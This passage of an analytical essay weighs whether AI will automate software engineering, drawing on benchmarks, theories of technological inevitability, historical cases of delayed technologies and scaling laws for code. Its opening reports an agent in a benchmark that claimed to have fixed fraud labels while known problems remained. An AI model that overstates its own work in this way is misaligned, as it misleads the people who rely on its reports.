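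*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) also finds that agents struggle to keep finding and repairing faults. Software tasks were among the easiest in this benchmark, which also covers science, games and documents. But half of the 24 tasks that no model solved required auditing something and repairing it. The models made almost no progress on most of the hardest tasks.

Then someone has to decide whether the work is good enough. In another sudo L7 task, an agent had to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it began its report by claiming to have fixed the labeling while known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it could not fix without the actual data. A company that relies on a report like Opus's has to employ someone to check it, which reduces what the company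 saves on writing code.

### Are these limits temporary?

One reply is that none of this will matter for long, because the models improve so quickly. Good evidence supports this. Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on sudo L7 was 20 percentage points higher than that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only in September 2026. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even under Heiner and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, and the benchmark tests judgment, which people often say AI lacks.

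Two other measures show rapid improvement, though each has a drawback. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, reports that its measure of agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September. The two releases contain different projects and a different mix of agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) estimates that, among models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents learn during a task has doubled about every three months. Its 134 tasks, 36 of them in software and systems engineering, give each agent at least 12 hours and let it submit work repeatedly to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. The result is therefore good evidence about work with plentiful feedback, but less informative about the donation task, where the agent received no hint that it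 had done anything wrong.

But developers can turn some of this missing feedback into training material. Surge AI's researchers have already used experts' lists of criteria as rewards for training models, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* proposes using its tasks, with their hidden tests and quality criteria, in the same way. Writing such criteria takes expert time, so progress on judgment may cost more than progress on contest problems, which can be scored automatically. Progress on judgment may also be narrower if models learn what one set of experts looks for without improving elsewhere.

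Nobody has found a kind of ordinary software work that agents can never do. They occasionally succeeded even on version upgrades, their worst category in *Multi-step SWE*. But they are unreliable, so they are most useful where failures are easy to detect. A contest system can make five wrong submissions and still win with the sixth, whereas an agent working on a company's billing software might charge thousands of customers the wrong amount before anyone noticed the first mistake.

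## Does a technology that is possible generally get built?

No company has yet shown that its AI systems could replace all its software engineers, so anyone who expects an automated coder needs some other reason. One common reason is the general claim that people sooner or later build whatever is possible and useful. The history of invention offers some good evidence for this claim, but the evidence that such technologies get built eventually is much stronger than the evidence that they get built soon. It also covers only the inventions people made, and leaves out any they could have made but didn't.

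### The technological completion conjecture

The best-known version of the claim is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, which is roughly the loosest sense of the word, and the conjecture gives no date by which people will obtain these capabilities.

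The conjecture is about capabilities, which people might achieve in more than one way. If researchers neglect one technology, they may get the same capability from another, or general progress may make the neglected technology easy enough to develop with very little effort. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which parts fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills up. On this view, even if language models failed completely, some other kind of system might still outperform programmers in a century or two.

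Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to reach. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. The proviso could also fail if a catastrophe or a political decision ended all research. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it, so the conjecture supports no conclusion about programmers' jobs.

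Some summaries state the conjecture less carefully than Bostrom does. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, extends it to all technological capabilities that physics allows. Bostrom's version is more plausible because it is limited to "important" and "basic" capabilities, and nobody has a reason to pursue most of what physics allows. Writing software better than people do is surely important. But the definition of a superhuman coder also includes a speed and a price, and it is less clear that the conjecture covers those.

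### From possible to feasible

AI Impacts tries to show that superhuman AI is feasible as well as physically possible. Besides the copy of Niagara Falls, which is possible but out of reach, it gives an example from computing in which the goal is exactly specified and easy to check but still out of reach. A hash function turns any file into a short code. Computing the code takes a fraction of a second, but if the function is well designed, nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given code.

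This is a useful warning about programming, where people often take the existence of an automatic check as a sign that a goal is within reach. But a superhuman coder differs from both examples in how many solutions would work. Only one arrangement of water repeats Niagara Falls, and only a minute fraction of files produce a given code. The definition of a superhuman coder specifies only what the system does, how fast and how cheaply, so a vast number of systems might satisfy it. Partial success also helps, because a slightly better coding model is a product that can pay for the next attempt, while an almost correct file gives no clue to the correct one.

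People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but AI Impacts argues that this doesn't show they can build a different kind of mind on purpose.

AI Impacts has doubts about the incentives and concludes only that superhuman AI "seems likely" to be created. That conclusion doesn't support the page's opening claim that such AI is "very likely" to be created at some point. But AI Impacts uses "superhuman AI" to mean AI that would match people at virtually every task, so the argument should be somewhat stronger for programming alone.

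### Simultaneous inventions

The main historical evidence is that different people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They counted five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

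Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. They also thought that inventions are unknowable in advance, which makes their theory hard to use for forecasting one. *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (Ogburn, 1923) attributes this inevitability to the growth of knowledge. Inventors build on existing inventions, so a larger stock of them leads to more new ones, much as savings grow with compound interest. The book also describes obstacles, such as the difficulty of inventing things and spreading new ideas.

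The sociologist Robert K. Merton stated the conditions more exactly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators focus on the problem. Social needs or developments within a science can attract that attention. Merton's conditions therefore require that people choose to work on the problem, which physical possibility alone does not ensure.

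In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this argument to AI. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work and sells environments for training AI agents to AI laboratories. One of their examples is the modern process for making aluminum. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered it independently in 1886, so the world would have had the process that year even without Hall.

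Such cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But nobody was trying to stop people from making aluminum, so these cases are weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society, or every capable developer, decides against a technology.

The contest milestone partly resembles Hall and Héroult's simultaneous invention, since two developers' systems outscored the best humans in consecutive months. However, the contests were different, and the developers were less independent of each other than Hall and Héroult were. Even if OpenAI had stayed out of contests, AI would probably have beaten top human contestants soon afterwards.

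### The inventions nobody made

Lists of simultaneous inventions can't include feasible inventions that nobody made, so they can't show how often feasible inventions never get made.

The historical record could make invention look close to inevitable even if many feasible inventions were never made. Suppose that every feasible invention attracts independent inventors at random, with an average of one each. The Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of random events, then implies that 37% of feasible inventions have no inventor, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Historians would know only about the 63% that somebody made, and about 42% of those would have two or more independent inventors.

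If feasible inventions had three inventors on average, only 5% would be missing, and 84% of the known ones would have more than one inventor. Merton regarded multiple discovery as the dominant pattern in science, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote. If he was right, the missing share could be small. But inventions attract different amounts of interest. Twenty people may work on one problem while nobody works on another, and most of the cases on the list come from the crowded problems.

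*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, illustrates the gap with Roman concrete. Builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. Drago points out that if the Romans had never invented it, nobody would know anything was missing.

His other main example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the technologies developed independently by separate civilizations. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Whatever the cause, the Aztecs had the technology but did not put it to its most valuable use. The example casts more doubt on the claim that a technology will come into routine use once it arrives than on the claim that it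 will arrive.

### Is the order of discovery fixed?

Barnett and colleagues go further than the sociologists, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, because of physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives". In their view, bans and subsidies can change only the timing.

Part of their case is that inventions have prerequisites, which is true. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. But prerequisites fix the order of two inventions only when one depends on the other. Telescopes and electric lights don't depend on each other, so prerequisites alone don't determine which comes first. Having the prerequisites for an invention also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it.

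Drago argues that people can use this freedom to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. His best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He wants similar support for AI that assists workers. Barnett and colleagues reply that assistance will lose to automation in the long run because it needs a person's time. Somebody with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. A coding tool that a programmer has to supervise is limited in the same way, so the reply gives a reason to expect strong demand for an automated coder, but it does not show that developers will find a way to build one.

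The essay's other historical argument compares civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and bureaucracies, but only the Spanish had ocean-going ships and guns. This partial convergence over ten millennia is compatible with the completion conjecture but gives little support to a forecast for the next decade.

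Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of how quickly a technology can get built once it is possible. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of that level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years later.

This striking case dates feasibility by computing power alone, but developers also needed suitable methods and data. Drago points out that some of those came from decisions that the market did not force. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Different decisions might have made GPT-4 feasible later. So even if developers always build a technology soon after it becomes feasible,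 people can still influence when it becomes feasible.

Some critics object more broadly that history depends on small events. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different judgment might have led to a nuclear war, which could have halted most research for generations. Events like this could break Bostrom's condition that research continues, and they make any date less certain. Small events matter less for an invention that many well-funded groups are pursuing, since an accident at one laboratory doesn't stop the others.

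### When competition selects technologies

Competition is the most plausible way for incentives to override what people would otherwise choose. According to a theory called military-economic adaptationism, economic and military rivalry limits how societies can develop. A state or company may refuse a useful technology, but if its rivals adopt it and become richer or stronger, it has to do the same or fall behind. On this theory, the technology of a whole group of competing states may be fairly predictable over a century, even though one laboratory's choices in a given year are not.

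Milner and Solstad similarly argue, in *Technological Change and the International System*, that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. Because most states rely on technology invented abroad, this mainly concerns how quickly existing technologies spread. Competition to adopt an invention gives inventors a larger market, but it can't by itself solve the technical problem.

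The mechanism also works only when there are rivals, the advantage is large and fairly quick, and there is no good substitute. Barnett and colleagues accept much of this. They explain the restrictions on nuclear power by the availability of other fuels, and they concede that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, though its benefits would take decades to appear. They end up defending the claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

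Drago objects that this theory can't be tested, because an advantage can be called decisive if people build the technology and not decisive if they don't. The objection is a good one if the advantage is judged only afterwards, but it can be judged beforehand. A superhuman coder would by definition do the work of highly paid engineers much faster and more cheaply, and a company could benefit within months. The only other known technology that would do the same job is slightly weaker AI. Superhuman programming therefore fits the theory's conditions unusually well, and if developers could build it but still hadn't after many years, that would count against the theory.

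Even people who broadly accept technological determinism may reject fatalism. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing to the valley floor, which barriers can only delay. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, answers that lakes and glaciers hold plenty of water far above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much modern technology despite strong incentives to adopt it. They can do so partly because nobody conquers them for it, while companies in a competitive market have no similar protection from their rivals.

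### How belief in inevitability affects the outcome

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this recruiting explains the argument, since a company short of talent benefits if recruits believe that refusing would change nothing. He also has an interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to help individuals stay economically competitive. Neither interest shows that an argument is wrong, but the recruiting raises the possibility that believing a technology is inevitable makes it more likely to be built.

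*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that technological progress is inevitable through more than a century of writing. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that technological progress would be almost vertical by 2025. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, though he could not say how it would happen. Ten years later, he added that people would compete to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and in 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman described the coming progress as "unstoppable".

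Fisher and Severini distinguish such certainty from Bostrom's more modest view that these developments are likely. They argue that to be certain, a person would need to know that intelligence without biology is possible, that history will continue on its past course, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Confidence about programming requires less, because it doesn't depend on exponential progress across all technology, and a system that writes excellent software would be just as useful to a company even if philosophers denied that it was intelligent.

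They also argue that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is. A company that expects its rivals to succeed has a reason to spend more and move faster, which gives its rivals the same reason. This seems plausible, within limits. The money and researchers that such belief attracts can't make an infeasible system feasible, and people who expect a dangerous technology to arrive may also try harder to prevent it.

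### "Eventually" and "soon"

Writers who were confident that machines would surpass people have often been wrong about when. Bostrom points out that in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected this before 2000. In 1993 Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected it by 2045. The predicted date moved later by roughly a year for every year that passed.

A simple model helps separate the two claims. Suppose that once a system is feasible, developers build it at a constant rate of h per year. This means that in any short period, say a day, the chance that somebody builds it is h times the length of the period in years, however long they have been trying. Split t years into n equal periods. The chance that nobody succeeds in any of them is (1 - ht/n)^n, which approaches exp(-ht) as the periods get shorter. Therefore:

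P(arrival within t years of feasibility) = 1 - exp(-ht)

If h is 0.5 a year, the chance that the technology has arrived is 39% after one year and 92% after five, and the average wait is 1/h, or two years. If h is 0.01, the chance after five years is only 5%, and the average wait is a century. Arrival is certain in the long run in both cases, so someone could be right that a technology will eventually arrive without knowing whether it will arrive in their lifetime.

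The value 0.5 is only an illustration. It matches the two-year lag for GPT-4, but a single lag is weak evidence about a rate. At the usual 95% level, one wait of two years is compatible in this model with average waits from about six months to about 79 years. The model also measures the wait only from the point when the system becomes feasible. If an automated coder requires a method that nobody will discover for 20 years, a high h afterwards does not shorten those 20 years.

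A pause sets h to zero for a while and then lets it recover, whereas a lasting ban keeps it low. The table starts from h = 0.5 and compares a two-year pause that begins as soon as the technology is feasible, a ban that cuts h by 90%, and a ban that works perfectly.

| Policy | Arrival within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 39% | 92% | almost 100% |
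| Two-year pause | 0% | 78% | almost 100% |
| Ban that cuts h to 0.05 | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| Perfect, permanent ban | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pause delays every later date by two years and has almost no effect on whether the system ever arrives. It may have even less effect if chips and methods keep improving during it. If h were 1 after the pause, the chance of arrival within five years would be 95%, slightly higher than with no pause. The imperfect ban makes every wait ten times as long. Extending a wait from five years to 50 adds 45 years, which is longer than most programmers' careers, though Barnett and colleagues would call this merely delaying the inevitable.

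One developer's decision has a smaller but real effect, even when that developer can't prevent the outcome alone. If five developers each contribute 0.1 to h and one withdraws, the chance of arrival within five years falls from 92% to 86%, and the average wait grows by six months.

Arrival is certain in the long run only if h doesn't shrink too quickly. Bostrom similarly argues that civilizations that repeatedly risk collapse will eventually escape the pattern if each period brings some chance of escape, unless that chance falls towards zero fast enough. For a technology, h could fall because research gets harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If h started at 0.02 and fell at that pace, the technology would have only about a 31% chance of ever arriving. If h started at 0.5, the chance would still be above 99.9%, because the technology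 would very probably arrive in the first few years, before research had become much harder.

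## Which feasible technologies were delayed or never built, and why?

If people reliably built whatever was possible and useful, they would have passed up few valuable technologies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists many possible counterexamples, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and several kinds of medical research. She thinks worries about safety or ethics greatly slowed research or adoption in each case. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

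Her examples support that conclusion better for the use of technologies than for their arrival. Grace points out, for example, that hardly anyone in any country pursues genetic modification of humans, even without an international agreement and even though it might make a country more competitive. But someone in China did use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, and went to prison for it. One person breaking the norm against a technology is enough for it to arrive, even if nearly everyone else obeys and it stays rare.

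### Collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and about a dozen that it has not. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, describes dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet precursor of the internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidates in all, though he says that many need further study.

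These lists can't show how often feasible technologies fail to arrive. AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, so its cases are not a representative sample. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates are genuine, nobody knows how many feasible and valuable technologies there have been in total. The candidates would be 80% of 200 but less than 1% of 20,000. Maas adds that people remember the weapons that states built and forget those that were planned but never built, so his list may be far too short.

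It may also include cases that don't belong. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who found gasoline cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain it at least as well. The cases are more useful for learning what can stop a technology, and whether the same things could stop an AI that outperforms programmers.

### Human cloning

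Human cloning is the best-known candidate for a feasible technology that nobody has built. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, then implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, showed that this could work in mammals. Within about three months, a religious group called the Raëlians had founded a company, Clonaid, to clone humans. STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. Its curious no one has tried* (2020) reports that Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 and claimed 14 by 2004, but that few people believed it.

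Legal bans are only part of the explanation. Arsanjani's *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2017) traces the attempt at a treaty to a French and German proposal in 2001. Countries disagreed over whether to allow cloning for medical research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A later report from the UN's university called reproductive cloning inevitable. By then, about 50 UN members had banned it and 140 had not, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. Greely's *'A real mystery'* (2020) notes that the laws have changed little since.

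A better explanation is that cloning a healthy child may not yet be feasible. Scientists have cloned human embryos, but most cloned embryos in other species die before birth. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues transferred 484 cloned rhesus monkey embryos into 96 surrogates. Only one monkey was born alive, and it died within a day. The team then replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from ordinary fertilized embryos, and got one healthy male from 113 cloned embryos. Anyone who tried this in humans with similar results would put dozens of women through failed pregnancies, and would need doctors willing to help.

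Barnett and colleagues emphasize how long cloning would take to produce any competitive advantage. That delay explains why governments don't race to clone their best engineers, since the clones would need some twenty years to grow up. It doesn't explain why no wealthy individual has a cloned child, because a parent who wanted one would have what they wanted as soon as the child was born. The low success rate and the disgrace are more convincing reasons in that case.

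Some interest in human cloning remains. MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 (in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society) that the founder of the startup R3 Bio had pitched "brainless clones" as spare human bodies. Futurism reports that the company denies that it intends to create human clones.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power has proved feasible. It spread around the world from the 1950s and still generates about a fifth of American electricity. But AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that the United States had completed no reactor whose construction started after 1978, apart from two begun in 2013.

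In the early 1960s, local protesters in California stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, and similar protests elsewhere led to national organizations. These organizations never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction, which made plants more expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts is unsure whether opponents meant to raise costs this way or whether the regulator simply had no incentive to keep them down.

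Restricting reactor construction also kept the price high afterwards. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that the cost of building reactors at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as is usual for a new technology. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost almost in half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A country that stops building misses out on those savings, and the high price then becomes a reason not to build.

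The numbers partly support Barnett and colleagues' view that other fuels made nuclear power easy to give up. AI Impacts estimates that under better regulation, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion, or around 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Replacing natural gas with nuclear would save almost nothing. The larger benefit of replacing coal would be preventing thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution each year, but power companies can't charge for that.

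People could have given this explanation in 1970, when it was already obvious that the country had plenty of coal. It also fits France, which had little oil and turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. But it does not fit Italy, which also imports most of its fuel. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all its plants by 1990. Good substitutes make it easier for a country to forgo a technology, but whether it does so still depends on politics.

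### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

Substitutes are a weaker explanation for the delay in geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by dispersing reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It was proposed in 1974, but climate scientists treated research on it as taboo for decades. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments have remained rare because small advocacy groups have stopped them. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but showing this is hard without experiments.

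Global warming is not yet very expensive and the particles would work within months or years, so governments can wait to deploy them. That explains the lack of deployment better than the objection a determinist could raise, that nobody would pay because one country would bear the cost while the whole world benefited. The objection is serious, and AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. But if a country received 1% of the benefit, it would break even under the lowest estimate of the benefit and the highest estimate of the cost, since both would be $10 billion, and a large country should do better. The ability to wait does not explain the lack of research, which is mostly a result of the taboo and the protests.

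The need for permission also held back human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to quickly test whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Ethics boards have to approve such research, and they take the blame if a volunteer dies but get little credit for the lives a faster trial saves. Vaccine companies had only a modest incentive to push back, since they could expect to sell about as many vaccines a month or two later. Restraint delayed the vaccines by months in this case but did not prevent them.

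Believing that a technology is illegal can be enough to delay it. Maas writes that investors in England ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

### Movable type and penicillin

Some technologies are delayed by poor economics rather than by restraint. Chinese printers had movable type in the eleventh century, about 400 years before Johannes Gutenberg printed with it in Europe, but it had far less effect in China. A printer working in a European language needs only a few dozen letters, which can be reused on every page, while a printer working in Chinese has to make thousands of characters, at huge expense, before printing the first page. Movable type in China lacked a complement that would have improved its economics, a small set of symbols.

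Determinism explains this case well, since movable type spread where it was profitable. But it is little help in predicting dates, because four centuries passed between the invention of movable type and its greatest success. AI that writes software also needs complements, such as clear requirements and reliable tests, which many companies lack. That could delay its routine use in those companies, but it would not stop an AI laboratory from building it.

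Penicillin was delayed even though it had no opponents and no obvious missing complement. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Penicillin was difficult to purify, so it may not have been fully feasible in 1928. But for most of those years hardly anyone was trying, contrary to the premise that someone would pay to develop it.

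Eleven years is short by historical standards, but it matters for forecasts of the next few years. If the average wait for a feasible technology were 11 years, such a technology would have only a 37% chance of arriving within five years under the constant-rate model from the previous section.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Restrictions can also fail quickly. Strong encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s the United States classified it as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted people's communications while giving the government a way to read them. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years, as encryption software spread worldwide over the internet.

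Barnett and colleagues are arguing for inevitability and give this case only one sentence, but their explanation is plausible. Anyone with a computer could copy encryption software at almost no cost, and programmers outside the United States could write their own. Businesses and individuals benefited as soon as they installed it. For people who wanted to keep secrets from governments, a program with a government back door was a poor substitute. The government tried to stop the technology from spreading and could not, so none of the three premises failed.

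### How programming AI compares

The table compares programming AI, meaning systems at or near the automated coder milestone, with three of these cases.

| | Human cloning | U.S. nuclear power | Encryption in the 1990s | Programming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other ways to have children | Coal and gas | Poor | Human programmers and weaker AI |
| Speed of payoff | At birth for parents, decades for states | Slow, after years of construction | Immediate | Months for users, longer for developers |
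| Capable developers | Few | Few | Many, in many countries | Few at the frontier, more later |
| Visibility of the work | Low | High | Low | Data centers visible, their use much less so |
| Scarce equipment | Donated eggs and surrogate mothers | Reactors and nuclear fuel | None | Large numbers of advanced chips |

AI development pays off quickly, which strongly favors the arrival of AI that outperforms human programmers. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* estimates that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Developers can sell each improved coding model, whereas a nuclear plant earns nothing until it is finished. Maas notes that unilateral restraint has been easier when a project was long and uncertain and yielded nothing profitable along the way. AI research was once more like that. In the early 1990s,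 the U.S. military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

The substitutes are harder to judge. Human programmers can already do the work, so a society that gave up an automated coder would still have software, just as Americans still have electricity. But a company would be at a disadvantage if its competitors got the same software much faster and more cheaply. Weaker AI could reduce the loss, and the closer it came to the forbidden system, the less developers would gain by breaking the rules. However, they would also need less additional work to build that system.

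The small number of leading developers and their need for scarce chips make restraint more likely. AI Impacts argues that the lessons of nuclear power apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to tell a data center that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognize. A taboo like the one on geoengineering is also harder to establish in a field where so many people have already invested their careers.

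The largest difference is how much restraint would be enough. American policy limited nuclear power, even though the country still got about a fifth of its electricity from it. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered. States abandoned most of them, which is an impressive record for non-proliferation, but the bomb had still arrived. Cutting off customers' access to a model, as the U.S. government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, also comes too late to prevent arrival, because the model already exists.

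By that standard, most of these cases count as arrivals. Reactors, movable type, penicillin, challenge trials and strong encryption all existed, even if people used them late or rarely. Only cloned humans and large-scale geoengineering never existed, and human cloning may not have been feasible. These cases give good reason to doubt that programming AI will be used routinely everywhere as soon as it works, but much less reason to doubt that some laboratory will build it.

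Restraint would also get harder over time. Developers need many scarce chips to train a leading model, so at that stage programming AI resembles nuclear power. Once someone publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it as easily as an encryption program, though running it at scale still takes a lot of hardware.

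## How does more computing turn into better programming?

Developers can use computing power to improve a coding model by training it to predict more text and code, training it further on tasks that a program can grade, or letting it do more work on each task once it is in use. Extra computing brings fairly predictable gains with each method, but these are gains in prediction or test results. Whether more computing will also produce an automated coder depends on how closely prediction and test results match good programming.

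### Predicting code

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text and code one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is measured by the loss, which is the average of -ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss.

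A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a, b and E from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, for example because nobody can predict which of several equally good names a programmer will give a variable. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D.

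*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to 117 models trained on code and found that a is about 0.49 and b about 0.30. Ten times as many parameters therefore cuts A/N^a by about two-thirds, and ten times as much data halves B/D^b. Halving B/D^b again takes another tenfold increase in data, so returns diminish steadily, with no sudden stop.

The fit gave E a value of 0.22, but this apparent limit on how well any model can predict code may come from the choice of formula. A more flexible formula with no such limit fitted the data better. When the team trained a new model on a larger budget, the simple formula predicted a loss 3.4% too high, while the flexible one was off by about 0.1%.

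Data could be a more serious constraint. The best of the team's larger models used 150 tokens of code per parameter, while the usual rule for ordinary text is about 20. The flexible formula implies that the best ratio rises with computing budgets. High-quality code is scarce, so developers could run short of it before they run short of chips.

A lower loss also doesn't correspond to any fixed level of programming skill. Suppose whether a 200-token function works depends on one token, which must be "<=" and not "<". If the model's probability for the right symbol rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss over the function falls by only about 0.011, but the function goes from usually wrong to usually right. Slightly better guesses about the wording of comments could reduce the loss just as much without making any program work. A perfect predictor of public code would also reproduce its bugs.

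*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18. On the others it improved suddenly or erratically, showed no trend, or got worse. Most of the well-known tests in the set concern language and general knowledge, so the exact share may not apply to programming. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result, in which models with the same loss have similar abilities if trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore reasonably expect lower loss to bring more skill, but can't predict the loss at which a model could replace an engineer.

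### Learning from tests

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes successful behavior more likely. For programming, the reward is often verifiable, meaning a program computes it by running tests.

The function from earlier should return the earliest date in a list, with dates written as day/month/year. In the first test, the list contains 9/2/2026 and 10/3/2026, and the correct answer is 9 February. In the second, the list contains 5/6/2026 and 1/6/2026, and the correct answer is 1 June. The model writes four programs, and the training software runs both tests on each. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

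| What the program does | First test | Second test | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the date that comes first alphabetically | Fail | Pass | 0 | -0.25 |
| Returns the first date in the list | Pass | Fail | 0 | -0.25 |
| Converts the text to dates and picks the earliest | Pass | Pass | 1 | +0.75 |
| Converts the text to dates and picks the latest | Fail | Fail | 0 | -0.25 |

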